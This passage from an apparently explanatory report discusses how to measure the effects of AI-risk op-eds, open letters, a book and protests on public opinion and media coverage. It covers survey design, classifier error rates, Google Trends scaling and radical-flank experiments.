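To estimate an op-ed's lasting effect on national opinion, an evaluator can multiply its reach by its effect, as before, and then by the share of the effect that lasts:

*national change = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts*

Coppock and colleagues estimated that a typical op-ed in a major newspaper has about 400,000 readers, and that even the most successful reaches about 0.2 percent of American adults. If 10 percent of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points, or by 0.01 if half of the effect fades.

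All three numbers are uncertain, so each needs a range. People who only heard about the op-ed need separate ranges, because there are more of them and the effect on them may be negative. The figures here are guesses for an op-ed as widely discussed as Yudkowsky's:

| | Read the op-ed | Only heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 0.1% to 2% | 5% to 30% |
| Immediate effect on support for a halt | +5 to +20 points | −2 to +3 points |
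| Share of the effect left after a month | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| Change in national support | +0.001 to +0.3 points | −0.45 to +0.68 points |

The last row multiplies the extreme values, which makes the ranges too wide, since an evaluator is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about everything. If the three guesses in the first column are independent and equally reliable, a fairer range for readers is about 0.003 to 0.11 points. The second column matters more because, on these guesses, whether the op-ed helped or hurt depends on which way it moved people who never read it, and experiments that show people the whole text can't measure that.

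An op-ed can have a larger effect on a small, important audience. Suppose that 30 percent of the congressional staff who work on technology read it, that it persuades 12 percent of those readers, and that half of the effect lasts. Support among these staff would rise by 1.8 points, which is modest but 180 times the 0.01-point change in the general public.

Op-eds are also cheap. Coppock and colleagues estimate that ghost-writing and placing one costs $5,000 to $25,000, or roughly 50 cents to $3 for each mind changed. An op-ed can therefore be worth publishing even though polls won't detect its effect.

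### Making the next campaign measurable

An organizer who wants to know whether a campaign worked has to run a baseline survey before it starts. The survey should measure trust in the organizers as well as fear of AI, because measuring fear alone would miss any loss of trust.

The organizer should also register a prediction, for example that a week after publication, support for a halt will be at least 3 points higher where the op-ed has appeared than where it hasn't, and trust in AI researchers will be no more than 2 points lower. A critic can register a different prediction about the same data.

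The organizer then needs to randomize the release. King and colleagues explain that a national launch provides little information because it counts as one observation, however many millions of people it reaches. Forty local op-eds are more informative. The organizer pairs similar cities and flips a coin in each pair to decide which city's newspaper publishes first. The other city serves as the comparison until its newspaper publishes.

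With 100 interviews in each of 40 cities, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.4 points, or somewhat more because people in the same city tend to resemble one another. If 5 percent of residents read the op-ed and it persuades a fifth of them, opinion in the city moves by 1 point, which the survey will probably miss. The organizer would do better to count outcomes that a few readers can visibly change, such as calls to the local member of Congress or sign-ups from each city.

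Organizers who mostly care about officials can randomize people instead. Suppose a group has the email addresses of 30,000 policy professionals and sends its op-ed to a random half. If 7 percent of each half answer a survey afterward, each half will have about 1,050 respondents, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. An op-ed that persuades 12 percent of its readers would produce that difference if half of the respondents who were sent it had read it.

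Comparisons between cities fail if the op-ed spreads. An article in a Cleveland newspaper can spread online within hours, and readers in Pittsburgh are then no longer a comparison group. King and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing weeks for the whole country. That method suits a long series of articles, but they needed 35 pairs of weeks and spent nearly five years winning the outlets' cooperation and coordinating the work.

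Staggering a launch also makes it weaker. The pause letter was news partly because more than a thousand people had signed it, some of them famous, and because it came out everywhere at once. If the institute had released it in one city at a time, it would have been old news after the first city, and opponents would have had time to prepare replies. The experiment would then have measured the effect of a slower, quieter launch than the one the institute wanted. Random dates also don't suit op-eds that respond to events, and people who think that AI may soon kill everyone will be reluctant to delay a warning for the sake of a control group.

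As a compromise, the organizer can launch the letter everywhere on one day and randomize only the follow-up, such as local op-eds, public talks or emails to officials. The organizer keeps the impact of the launch and learns what the follow-up added, but still has to judge the launch itself from polls and timing.

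## Measuring changes in media coverage and tone

News archives have a great advantage over polls. Nobody can go back and ask Americans what they thought about AI on the day before the pause letter became public, but an evaluator can still count what newspapers printed that day. The hard part is deciding what to count, because someone who says that a warning "changed the media conversation" could mean any of four things:

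- Coverage of the episode: how many articles report the op-ed, letter or book itself.
- Coverage of the subject: how many articles discuss human extinction from AI, whether or not they mention the episode.
- Tone toward the claim: whether articles treat extinction as a real possibility.
- Tone toward the people: whether articles treat those who issue the warning as serious and honest.

An op-ed, letter or protest can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) singled out the signatories Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon.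 Famous names get a statement into the news, but a story about Prince Harry may tell readers little about why superintelligence would be dangerous.

Coverage can also take a different tone toward a claim than toward the people making it. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that they were earnest and not grifters, but "just wrong." The *Washington Post*'s reviewer granted that they were experts but compared them to "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored." A coder who gave each review a single score would miss this difference, which matters to anyone checking for a loss of credibility.

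Quotations cause a similar problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A coder should attribute that hostility to Sacks and record it separately from the tone of the reporter's own words.

### Why negative words can signal agreement

The usual automatic measure of tone is a sentiment score, which rates a text by how pleasant or unpleasant its words are. It works tolerably for restaurant reviews but can mislead in coverage of AI risk, because a journalist who accepts that AI could kill everyone will write about catastrophe and death, and the article will get a very negative score. For example, one *Guardian* critic called a book warning of extinction from AI "chillingly plausible," which is strong praise for its argument, while the *Observer*'s reviewer found it "a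 lot of fun" but wasn't convinced.

Someone who rejects the warning can also use negative words. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects to data centers and "AI war machines" and sees talk of an apocalypse as a way of ignoring them. This article and the *Guardian*'s praise for the book would probably get similar sentiment scores.

More elaborate measures can have the same flaw. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Malaga, built an "AI anxiety index" from 1,682 headlines in ten European and American newspapers. It looked for headlines that present AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. The index is a reasonable measure of unease about the technology, but it may not distinguish fear of extinction from fear of surveillance.

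A better method is to have a coder record whether each article treats extinction as a serious possibility, rejects the idea, reports that other people believe it, or doesn't mention it. Many news reports say only that experts have issued a warning, and counting these as agreement would make any well-publicized letter look persuasive.

### From an archive to a percentage

The first step is to choose a set of outlets and keep it the same throughout. Ryazanov and colleagues started with the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which left 18. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles they collected came from the six months before ChatGPT's release, so Fox counted for far more in the second half of their data than in the first.

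A change in the mix of outlets can create a trend by itself. Suppose one outlet takes extinction seriously in 40 percent of its AI articles and another in 10 percent. If those rates stay the same but the first outlet's share of all the articles grows from 20 to 60 percent, the overall figure rises from 16 to 28 percent. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating the change within each outlet and then averaging the results.

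When searching for coverage, it is safer to collect everything about AI and sort it afterward than to search for specific terms. A search for "extinction" would miss many stories about the pause letter, which doesn't contain the word. A search for "existential threat" would find articles about what chatbots might do to newspapers or to Google. Vocabulary also changes, so a query written in 2023 might leave out "superintelligence" or "p(doom)", a slang term for someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

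Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, did this with 40 keywords drawn from *New York Times* articles and a database of AI failures. They found 921,057 links from January 2022 to October 2024 in six countries. Removing news aggregators and press-release sites left 178,172, but they could download only 31,252 of those articles. Most of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. If the missing articles differ in tone from the others, no later step can correct for it.

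Then the evaluator removes copies. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates from the 15,539 articles they had retrieved. Copies can arise when several outlets run the same news agency report. For example, the Associated Press report on the superintelligence statement appeared on *Fortune*'s website (O'Brien, 2025) and on a Houston news site (Associated Press, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, 2025). An evaluator should count these as one story when measuring how many newsrooms thought the statement worth a reporter's time, but include both when estimating how many readers could have seen it.

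After that, two people independently code a random sample by hand. Ryazanov and colleagues had two annotators code 400 sentences about danger, and they agreed on more than 75 percent. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Two coders who each put 65 percent of sentences in one category and the rest in another at random would agree on about 55 percent.

In a large archive, a classifier can label the articles that nobody has coded by hand. A classifier is a program, nowadays usually a language model, and the evaluator tests it against the hand-coded articles. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of relevant articles that the classifier flagged). A perfect score is 1. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that described some effect of AI, and it scored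 0.82 on 300 articles.

GPT-4o's errors were also biased in one direction, which that score does not show. When the researchers coded their 300 articles by hand, they found an effect of AI in 77 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. GPT-4o found one in only 67 percent of the full collection, so it probably missed more effects than it falsely reported. That 10-point gap is as large as many of the changes that an evaluator of open letters would hope to detect.

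### What a classifier's mistakes do to a trend

Suppose that the share of AI articles accepting extinction as a serious possibility rises from 30 to 40 percent after a letter. The classifier mislabels 15 percent of articles in each direction: it misses 15 percent of those that accept the claim and wrongly flags 15 percent of those that don't. It will report

*before: 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 70 = 36 percent*

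*after: 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 60 = 43 percent*

The true shift of 10 points has shrunk to 7. In general,

*reported shift = true shift × (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)*

and here the multiplier is 0.7. An evaluator who knows the error rates can divide by it and recover the 10 points.

The error rates are estimates too. If 210 of 300 hand-coded articles don't accept the claim and the measured false positive rate is 15 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent. Across that range, the corrected starting level would vary from 25 to 35 percent, but the corrected shift would vary only from 9 to 11 points. Classifiers are therefore more reliable for measuring changes than levels, as long as their error rates stay the same.

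A classifier's error rates may change after an open letter is published. Suppose the true share of articles about existential risk from AI stays at 30 percent, but more journalists start calling AI an "existential threat" to schools and search engines, and the false positive rate rises from 15 to 20 percent. The reported share would then rise from 36 to 39.5 percent. The evaluator should hand-code articles from both before and after the letter and measure the error rates separately for each period.

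Rare subjects are harder to measure. If the true share doubles from 2 to 4 percent, this classifier will report a rise from 16.4 to 17.8 percent. At 2 percent, about nine in ten of the articles it flags will be mistakes, and a random sample of 300 articles would contain only about six genuine examples to test it on. For a rare subject such as extinction, a better method is to collect likely articles with a keyword search, have people read all of them, and check a sample of the articles the search missed.

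### What studies of the coverage have found

Large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still scarce, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). Most studies compare the periods before and after ChatGPT, and none of those described here isolates the effect of the 2023 letters.

In the 5,846 articles about AI that Ryazanov and colleagues analyzed, from June 2022 through May 2023, the monthly average rose slightly more than sixfold, from 132 before ChatGPT to 842 after, although their abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention. Even sixfold may be too high, because they collected the articles through Google, which may favor recent results. The share of articles with at least one sentence linking AI to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mainly because coverage of AI as a whole grew.

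Articles also mentioned AI more often after ChatGPT, which gave each one more chances to mention danger. But the proportion of danger-related language within sentences about AI also rose by about a quarter, and sentences about someone issuing a warning became three times as common relative to the rest. The researchers read this as a shift toward caution and perhaps alarm. It could partly be coverage of the episodes themselves, since reports on open letters usually mention experts' warnings.

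Two annotators coded sentences about danger by hand. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 percent in one annotator's coding and from 31 to 67.5 percent in the other's. Many of these sentences were about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share about vague threats roughly doubled, to around 30 percent, but the published categories don't show how many sentences were about extinction.

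Other studies suggest that extinction was a small part of the coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which used hand-coded Swedish articles, found that articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release and those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. A University of Nottingham blog post found only about 200 British newspaper articles about existential risk from AI between 2007 and 2023. These findings seem to conflict with Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which complained in 2023 that dystopian depictions had far outweighed utopian ones. Both could be right if most articles depicted neither dystopia nor utopia.

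Allaham and colleagues cover the longest period after the letters, but their categories are too broad to help much. Of 7,893 American articles that described harm from AI, 37 percent were about social, economic or environmental harm and 20 percent were about "AI system safety, failures and limitations." The latter category includes both human extinction and chatbots with weak guardrails. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm and loss of control, and left-leaning outlets about unreliable products. Reclassifying the articles more finely would give an evaluator monthly data for a year and a half after the pause letter.

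Some of the change in media coverage came before any open letter. Columbia Journalism Review dates the surge in online coverage of ChatGPT to January and February 2023, when Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found less straightforward hype than the researchers had expected and more tension about where the technology was leading. These findings don't show how readers responded, which requires linking articles to the people who read them. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* did this by combining a repeated survey with an analysis of news about ChatGPT.

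### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends shows how popular a search term is, but not how many people searched for it. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for the term by the total for the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. Canback (2026), in *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, warns that the numbers are meaningful only as relative positions.

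The scaling can hide the change an evaluator is looking for. Suppose searches for "AI extinction" peaked at 100 on a chart of 2023, and the level in ordinary months doubled from 2 before the peak to 4 after it. In 2026, a new spike reaches five times the height of the old one. On a chart that covers both years, the 2023 peak drops to 20, and the ordinary months drop to 0.4 and 0.8. Google displays both of these lower values as "<1", so the doubling is no longer visible. Adding a popular term such as "Taylor Swift" to the chart has a similar effect.

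The scale also can't show more than a hundredfold increase, or two orders of magnitude, because it uses whole numbers up to 100. Yet Ryazanov and colleagues write that Google searches show interest in AI rising by "several orders of magnitude" after ChatGPT.

Some changes in search volume may not reflect public interest. In 2025, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high for eight weeks, and fell abruptly on 2 August. Interest in news normally fades more gradually, so automated searches or a change in Google's processing may be more likely causes. An evaluator who compared that July with October would have concluded that the book and the superintelligence statement had reduced interest.

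### The book and the superintelligence statement

An evaluator can measure how long a spike lasted by counting the weeks until coverage returns to its earlier range, and can check whether the baseline moved by comparing ordinary months well before and well after the episode. Suppose newspapers run 20 articles a month on extinction from AI, 200 in the month of a launch, and 30 a month after that. The spike adds 180 articles, and the higher baseline takes 18 months to add as many.

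The baseline number of articles about extinction can rise even as their share of AI coverage falls. If they went from 20 to 30 a month while all AI coverage doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, their share fell from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press reports of AI harms into 14 themes and tracks them by share, so a theme that it lists as declining may still be getting more articles than before.

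The available counts for spring 2023 stop too early to show how long the spike in coverage lasted. Ryazanov and colleagues' data end on 31 May, the day after the one-sentence statement, and the German monthly count of AI articles was still rising in May. New episodes came every few weeks, so coverage of one overlapped with coverage of the next.

Coverage of the book had a more distinct spike. Of 14 dated reviews in newspapers and magazines, 12 appeared by the end of September 2025 and the other two in late October. At least six appeared before the book was published on 16 September, so an evaluator who used that date as the start would count them in the baseline. These are prominent reviews, not a full count of the coverage. MIRI (2025) also reports that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that interviews with its authors had millions of views, and that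 journalists' reactions were "often polarized."

The book also came up much later, in ways that a simple count of mentions would record as lasting success. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) accompanied a video about the book the following March, but that organization already works to promote AI safety. In April the Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned the book because an account in the name of a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home had posted about it.

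The superintelligence statement was a one-day news event at first. The Associated Press and Semafor both reported it on 22 October, the day it was released, and the Future of Life Institute lists Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* among the outlets that covered it. It had more than 15,000 signatures by that evening and later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety. But signatures can come from the organizers' own mailing lists, and a list of outlets doesn't show when they stopped covering the story.

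People disagree about whether the two episodes moved the baseline, and those making claims about it haven't published counts. At the end of 2025, MIRI wrote that journalists covering the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. A few months later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Soares by saying that everybody else had moved on. Reporters may have mentioned the danger in passing but seldom written articles about it.

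Later events are some evidence against a large, lasting change. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering, in September 2026, that AI researchers seriously debate human extinction. If the book and the statement had made the idea familiar a year earlier, fewer people should have been surprised. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives view counts for earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's drew 6.1 million views in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first two days, although it came after both the book and the statement. This comparison is weak evidence because the posts had different authors and the views were counted over different time spans, but it doesn't suggest that the public had become much more receptive.

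Climate researchers can answer this kind of question because MeCCO, a media monitoring project at the University of Colorado, counts each month how many newspaper articles in each region of the world mention "climate change" or "global warming". It was able to report, for example, that no region set a new monthly record in 2025. If there were a similar count of articles that mention extinction from AI, an evaluator could compare January–August 2025 with January–August 2026. Those periods exclude both launches and end before Coxon's resignation. Any rise would still partly reflect a year of more capable models and the growing backlash against data centers.

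## Judging protests and the effect of radicals on moderates

Just Stop Oil was a tiny British climate group that blocked roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh between 2022 and 2025 to demand an end to new oil and gas licenses. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that newspapers mentioned the group far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small disruptions overshadowed an Extinction Rebellion march at least 100 times the size of any Just Stop Oil protest. Almost everyone in Britain had heard of the group, but only 16 percent of the public had a favorable view of it.

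Blocking a road makes news because it inconveniences people, which also makes them dislike the protesters. Reporters also tend to write about the disruption instead of the protesters' demands. In a sample of newspaper articles, the share that quoted activists roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people online, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy what it wanted.

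People who don't know what a group wants can dislike the group without turning against its demand. An evaluator therefore has to ask separately about the protesters, their cause, and the more moderate groups that share it. Support for a ban on new oil and gas licences fell in the summer of 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the government, which was arguing for new licences at the time. That is plausible, but the government's influence is hard to separate from that of the protests, because ministers used Just Stop Oil in their argument and called the opposition Labour Party its "political wing."

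### Protests and votes

Rain can be used to estimate what a real protest achieved. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places, and it has little to do with local politics, so comparing rainy places with dry ones can show the effect of turnout. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) found that places with good weather later had a stronger local movement, more support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

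The researchers estimated how many votes each additional protester produced by dividing the difference in votes between dry and rainy places by the difference in attendance, the same kind of ratio as in the study of disaster relief. If dry places had 100 more protesters and 1,000 more Republican votes than rainy ones, the estimate would be 10 votes per protester. The published paper says only that the number was well above one, while an early draft quoted by The American Prospect put it at seven to fourteen. The ratio includes indirect effects as well as any votes protesters won by persuading people themselves. For example, a larger rally may get more coverage and recruit more volunteers, who then campaign for a year and a half.

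The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests of the 1960s using several methods, including one based on rainfall. In one analysis, he compared similar counties that did and did not have a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow argues that the effects differed because newspapers covered the nonviolent protests as a story about civil rights and the others as a story about riots.

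Wasow's rainfall estimates suggest that the 137 violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. As a placebo test, he checked rain in the days before the assassination and in the weeks after most of the unrest had ended, and neither had a clear relationship with the vote. But when he compared counties without using rain, the loss was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. We can therefore be more confident that the violence reduced the Democratic vote than about the size of the reduction.

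### Experiments on radical tactics

Votes combine people's opinions of the protesters, the cause and the moderates. Experiments can measure these opinions separately, usually by describing a protest as peaceful to some readers and extreme to others.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments about protesters who blocked highways or vandalized property for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in all, according to Psyciencia. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. Support fell further when the action was more extreme.

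Many advocates hope for a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals make its moderates look reasonable and so win them support. The effect would be negative if people blamed the moderates for what the radicals did. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments, in which 2,772 participants read about two groups in the same movement. Depending on the participant, the first group had a moderate or a radical goal, and it either marched peacefully or used tactics such as throwing stones at the cars of oil company employees. The second group was moderate and was the same for every participant.

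When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radicals fell by 0.95 points, four times the moderates' gain.

A radical goal had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* made an extreme demand by an ordinary method, so these experiments give little support to the argument, sometimes made in its defense, that it made milder warnings look sensible. The experiments may also exaggerate the benefits of radical tactics, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily compare them.

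Other experiments have tested smaller parts of the question. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read about a British campus protest and 455 read about an American campaign against fracking. Radicals raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second their only effect was to lower support for themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which blockades and spray paint hurt the activists but not the wider movement. *Out of the labs and into the streets* found much the same in an American sample that read about protests, including some that scientists had joined.

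| Experiments | The protesters | Their cause | Moderate allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support in all six | Less support in five of six | Not reported in the abstract |
| French experiment | Less support | Less support | No gain found |
| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | No loss found | Slightly more support |
| *Out of the labs and into the streets* | Less support | No change in support for the policy | Not the main question |

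In the experiments, extreme tactics consistently made people dislike those who used them. The results differ on how those tactics affected support for the cause and for its moderates, so a critic can't show that a protest did harm just by citing the protesters' unpopularity.

### A survey before and after a blockade

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The research group Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had YouGov interview 1,741 people on the Friday before, then 1,415 of them again after the blockade. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2024.

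Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support for climate policies also rose, but the researchers think this was probably because the United Nations climate summit COP27 took place during the same fortnight. To separate Just Stop Oil's effect from the summit's, they checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, and found a statistically significant positive relationship (p = 0.007).

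Even if awareness caused the support, it explains only part of the rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point went with a gain of 0.09 in support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures are in scale points,

*0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02*

which is about a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. COP27 or something else must explain the rest. It could explain the first third as well, since people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both the blockade and the summit. The researchers reply that awareness of Just Stop Oil did not go with more support for climate policies, as it should have if climate news in general were responsible. That is a reasonable check, but it can't rule out that the summit affected opinions of Friends of the Earth and of climate policies differently.

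As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, their support for climate policies tended to rise if they already identified with Friends of the Earth and fall if they didn't. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant when the researchers looked at changes over the fortnight.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from calling very different actions "protest". The Tea Party held rallies, Just Stop Oil blocked traffic, and the unrest of April 1968 included violence. Studies also measure different outcomes. A rally can win elections by recruiting volunteers even if it persuades nobody who watches it on television, and a survey experiment would miss that effect.

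Familiarity may explain why experiments tend to find more harm than studies of real protests do. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) points out that experimenters usually invent an activist group, so they measure a first reaction, which may be mostly annoyance. Outside experiments, people hear about the same group for months and may get used to it or stop paying attention.

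Their own study followed German news about Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. They used GPT-4 Turbo to rate 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the 30 days after coverage of Last Generation increased, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future than the researchers would otherwise have expected. So did comments on left-leaning news sites, while comments on right-leaning sites became less favorable. These patterns did not last, and over longer periods the only radical flank effect was a negative one, in comments on left-leaning sites. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the study suggests that anyone relying on a single survey a week after a blockade could easily mistake a brief effect for a permanent one.

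How worried people already are may also influence a protest's effect. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern rose after climate protests in Germany, particularly while the public was not yet broadly aware of the consequences of climate change. It found no significant backlash against the cause from confrontational tactics.

### Protests against AI so far

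AI protests are still small. PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on advanced AI, drew around 1,000 people on 21 November 2026 to what it called its largest rally yet, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). In July, hundreds marched in San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). But a rally in the city on 17 September drew about two dozen people, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), in the same month that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was widely reported. A German newspaper, the Walsroder Zeitung, ran a headline offering to explain why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets (*PauseAI*, 2026).

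Some of the larger events are only partly about extinction. On 20 October activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen of them outside OpenAI's office, some with signs about data centers using too much water. The organizer was Irreplaceable, a new group created by climate activists and by civil rights and union leaders. Extinction Rebellion helped organize a march of several hundred people to Downing Street on 5 December, where protesters carried placards about AI stopping humanity and also demanded limits on data centers. An evaluator who counts all of this as AI risk advocacy will overstate how many people protest because they fear extinction.

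A few activists have gone further. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In September 2025, several people went on hunger strike, some outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and others outside Google DeepMind's in London. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn was to serve 14 days in jail after a conviction tied to an AI protest.

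These protests have attracted some hostile coverage. Eastman (2026) put the word "protests" in quotation marks in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. But nobody seems to have surveyed the public before and after any of the protests, so claims that they helped or hurt rest mostly on studies of other movements.

An evaluator should consider violence separately from peaceful protest. The accusation that one man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home is not evidence about people who march lawfully or who sit in a doorway and accept arrest. But it could affect what the public thinks of them, which makes it a confounder for any protest held around that time. Simpson and colleagues warn that a movement's opponents can cancel the benefit of a radical flank by convincing people that radicals and moderates are one group.

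### How far the climate results apply to AI

A public that has never heard of the radicals can't compare them with the moderates. Before the M25 blockade, 87 percent of people in the survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Probably far fewer can name PauseAI or Stop AI. Suppose that 10 percent of adults know of a radical AI group and that a third of those also know of a moderate one, such as the Center for AI Safety. If radical tactics raised their support for the moderates by 4 points on a 100-point scale, as in Simpson's climate experiment, the national average would rise by

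*0.10 × 0.33 × 4 ≈ 0.13 points*

Any harm to the moderates would be equally small, for the same reason. For now, fewer people are probably watching than either critics or supporters of a blockade think. The critics fear it will discredit the whole field, and the supporters hope it will make the field look moderate.

The rainfall method won't work yet either. Like the Tea Party's day of rallies, October's walkout took place in many cities at once. But suppose each rally drew two dozen people in dry weather and a third fewer in rain. A rainy city would have had eight fewer protesters. Even if each protester added ten votes, the difference would be 80 votes, too few to notice in a congressional election.

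The German finding about concern may or may not apply to AI protests. Most Americans already say they are worried about AI, which leaves protesters less room to raise concern. But few voters rank AI among their most important issues, so a protest might do more by getting people to give higher priority to a worry they already have.

The biggest difference from the climate movement may be who the moderates are. Many of the best-known people who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, whereas Friends of the Earth doesn't work for oil companies. If a blockade of Anthropic makes the company's own safety researchers look reasonable, a survey would show a positive radical flank effect. But the public may also conclude that the company is in good hands, which is the opposite of what the protesters want.

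The protesters also depend on these moderates. In September 2026, campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). If worry rose that week, an evaluator would have to work out whether people were responding to the protest or to Hubinger's estimate.

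### A survey for the next large protest

Organizers usually announce large marches weeks ahead, which gives pollsters time to prepare. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes a useful model, a set of surveys from April 2022 of about 2,000 people before, during and after a wave of protests. Interviewing the same people each time would measure changes in opinion more precisely. A pollster could interview 3,000 adults in the week before the march, the week after it, and three months later to see what lasted. If the correlation between people's answers before and after the march is 0.8, this panel could detect a change of about 1.6 percentage points.

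The order of the questions matters, so the pollster should start with the Existential Risk Observatory's question about likely causes of extinction. The pollster should then ask whether people support a moratorium, then ask about moderate groups and company researchers separately, and ask about the protesters last. The list of groups should include an invented one, to show how many people claim to have heard of a group when they haven't.

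Being interviewed before a protest may make people more likely to notice it, as Social Change Lab suspected after the M25 study. After the march, the pollster should therefore also survey 1,000 people who were not interviewed beforehand. As a placebo test, the pollster should run the same pair of surveys during a fortnight with no protest.

Most people won't notice the march, though. If 10 percent do and it changes their support for a moratorium by 5 points, the national change is half a point, and the panel would need about 31,000 people to detect it. The pollster can instead randomly assign another 6,000 people to read a real news report about the march, a similar report about a blockade, or an unrelated story. With 2,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.4 points. Multiplying the effect of reading about the march by the share of the panel who noticed it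 gives a rough estimate of the national change.

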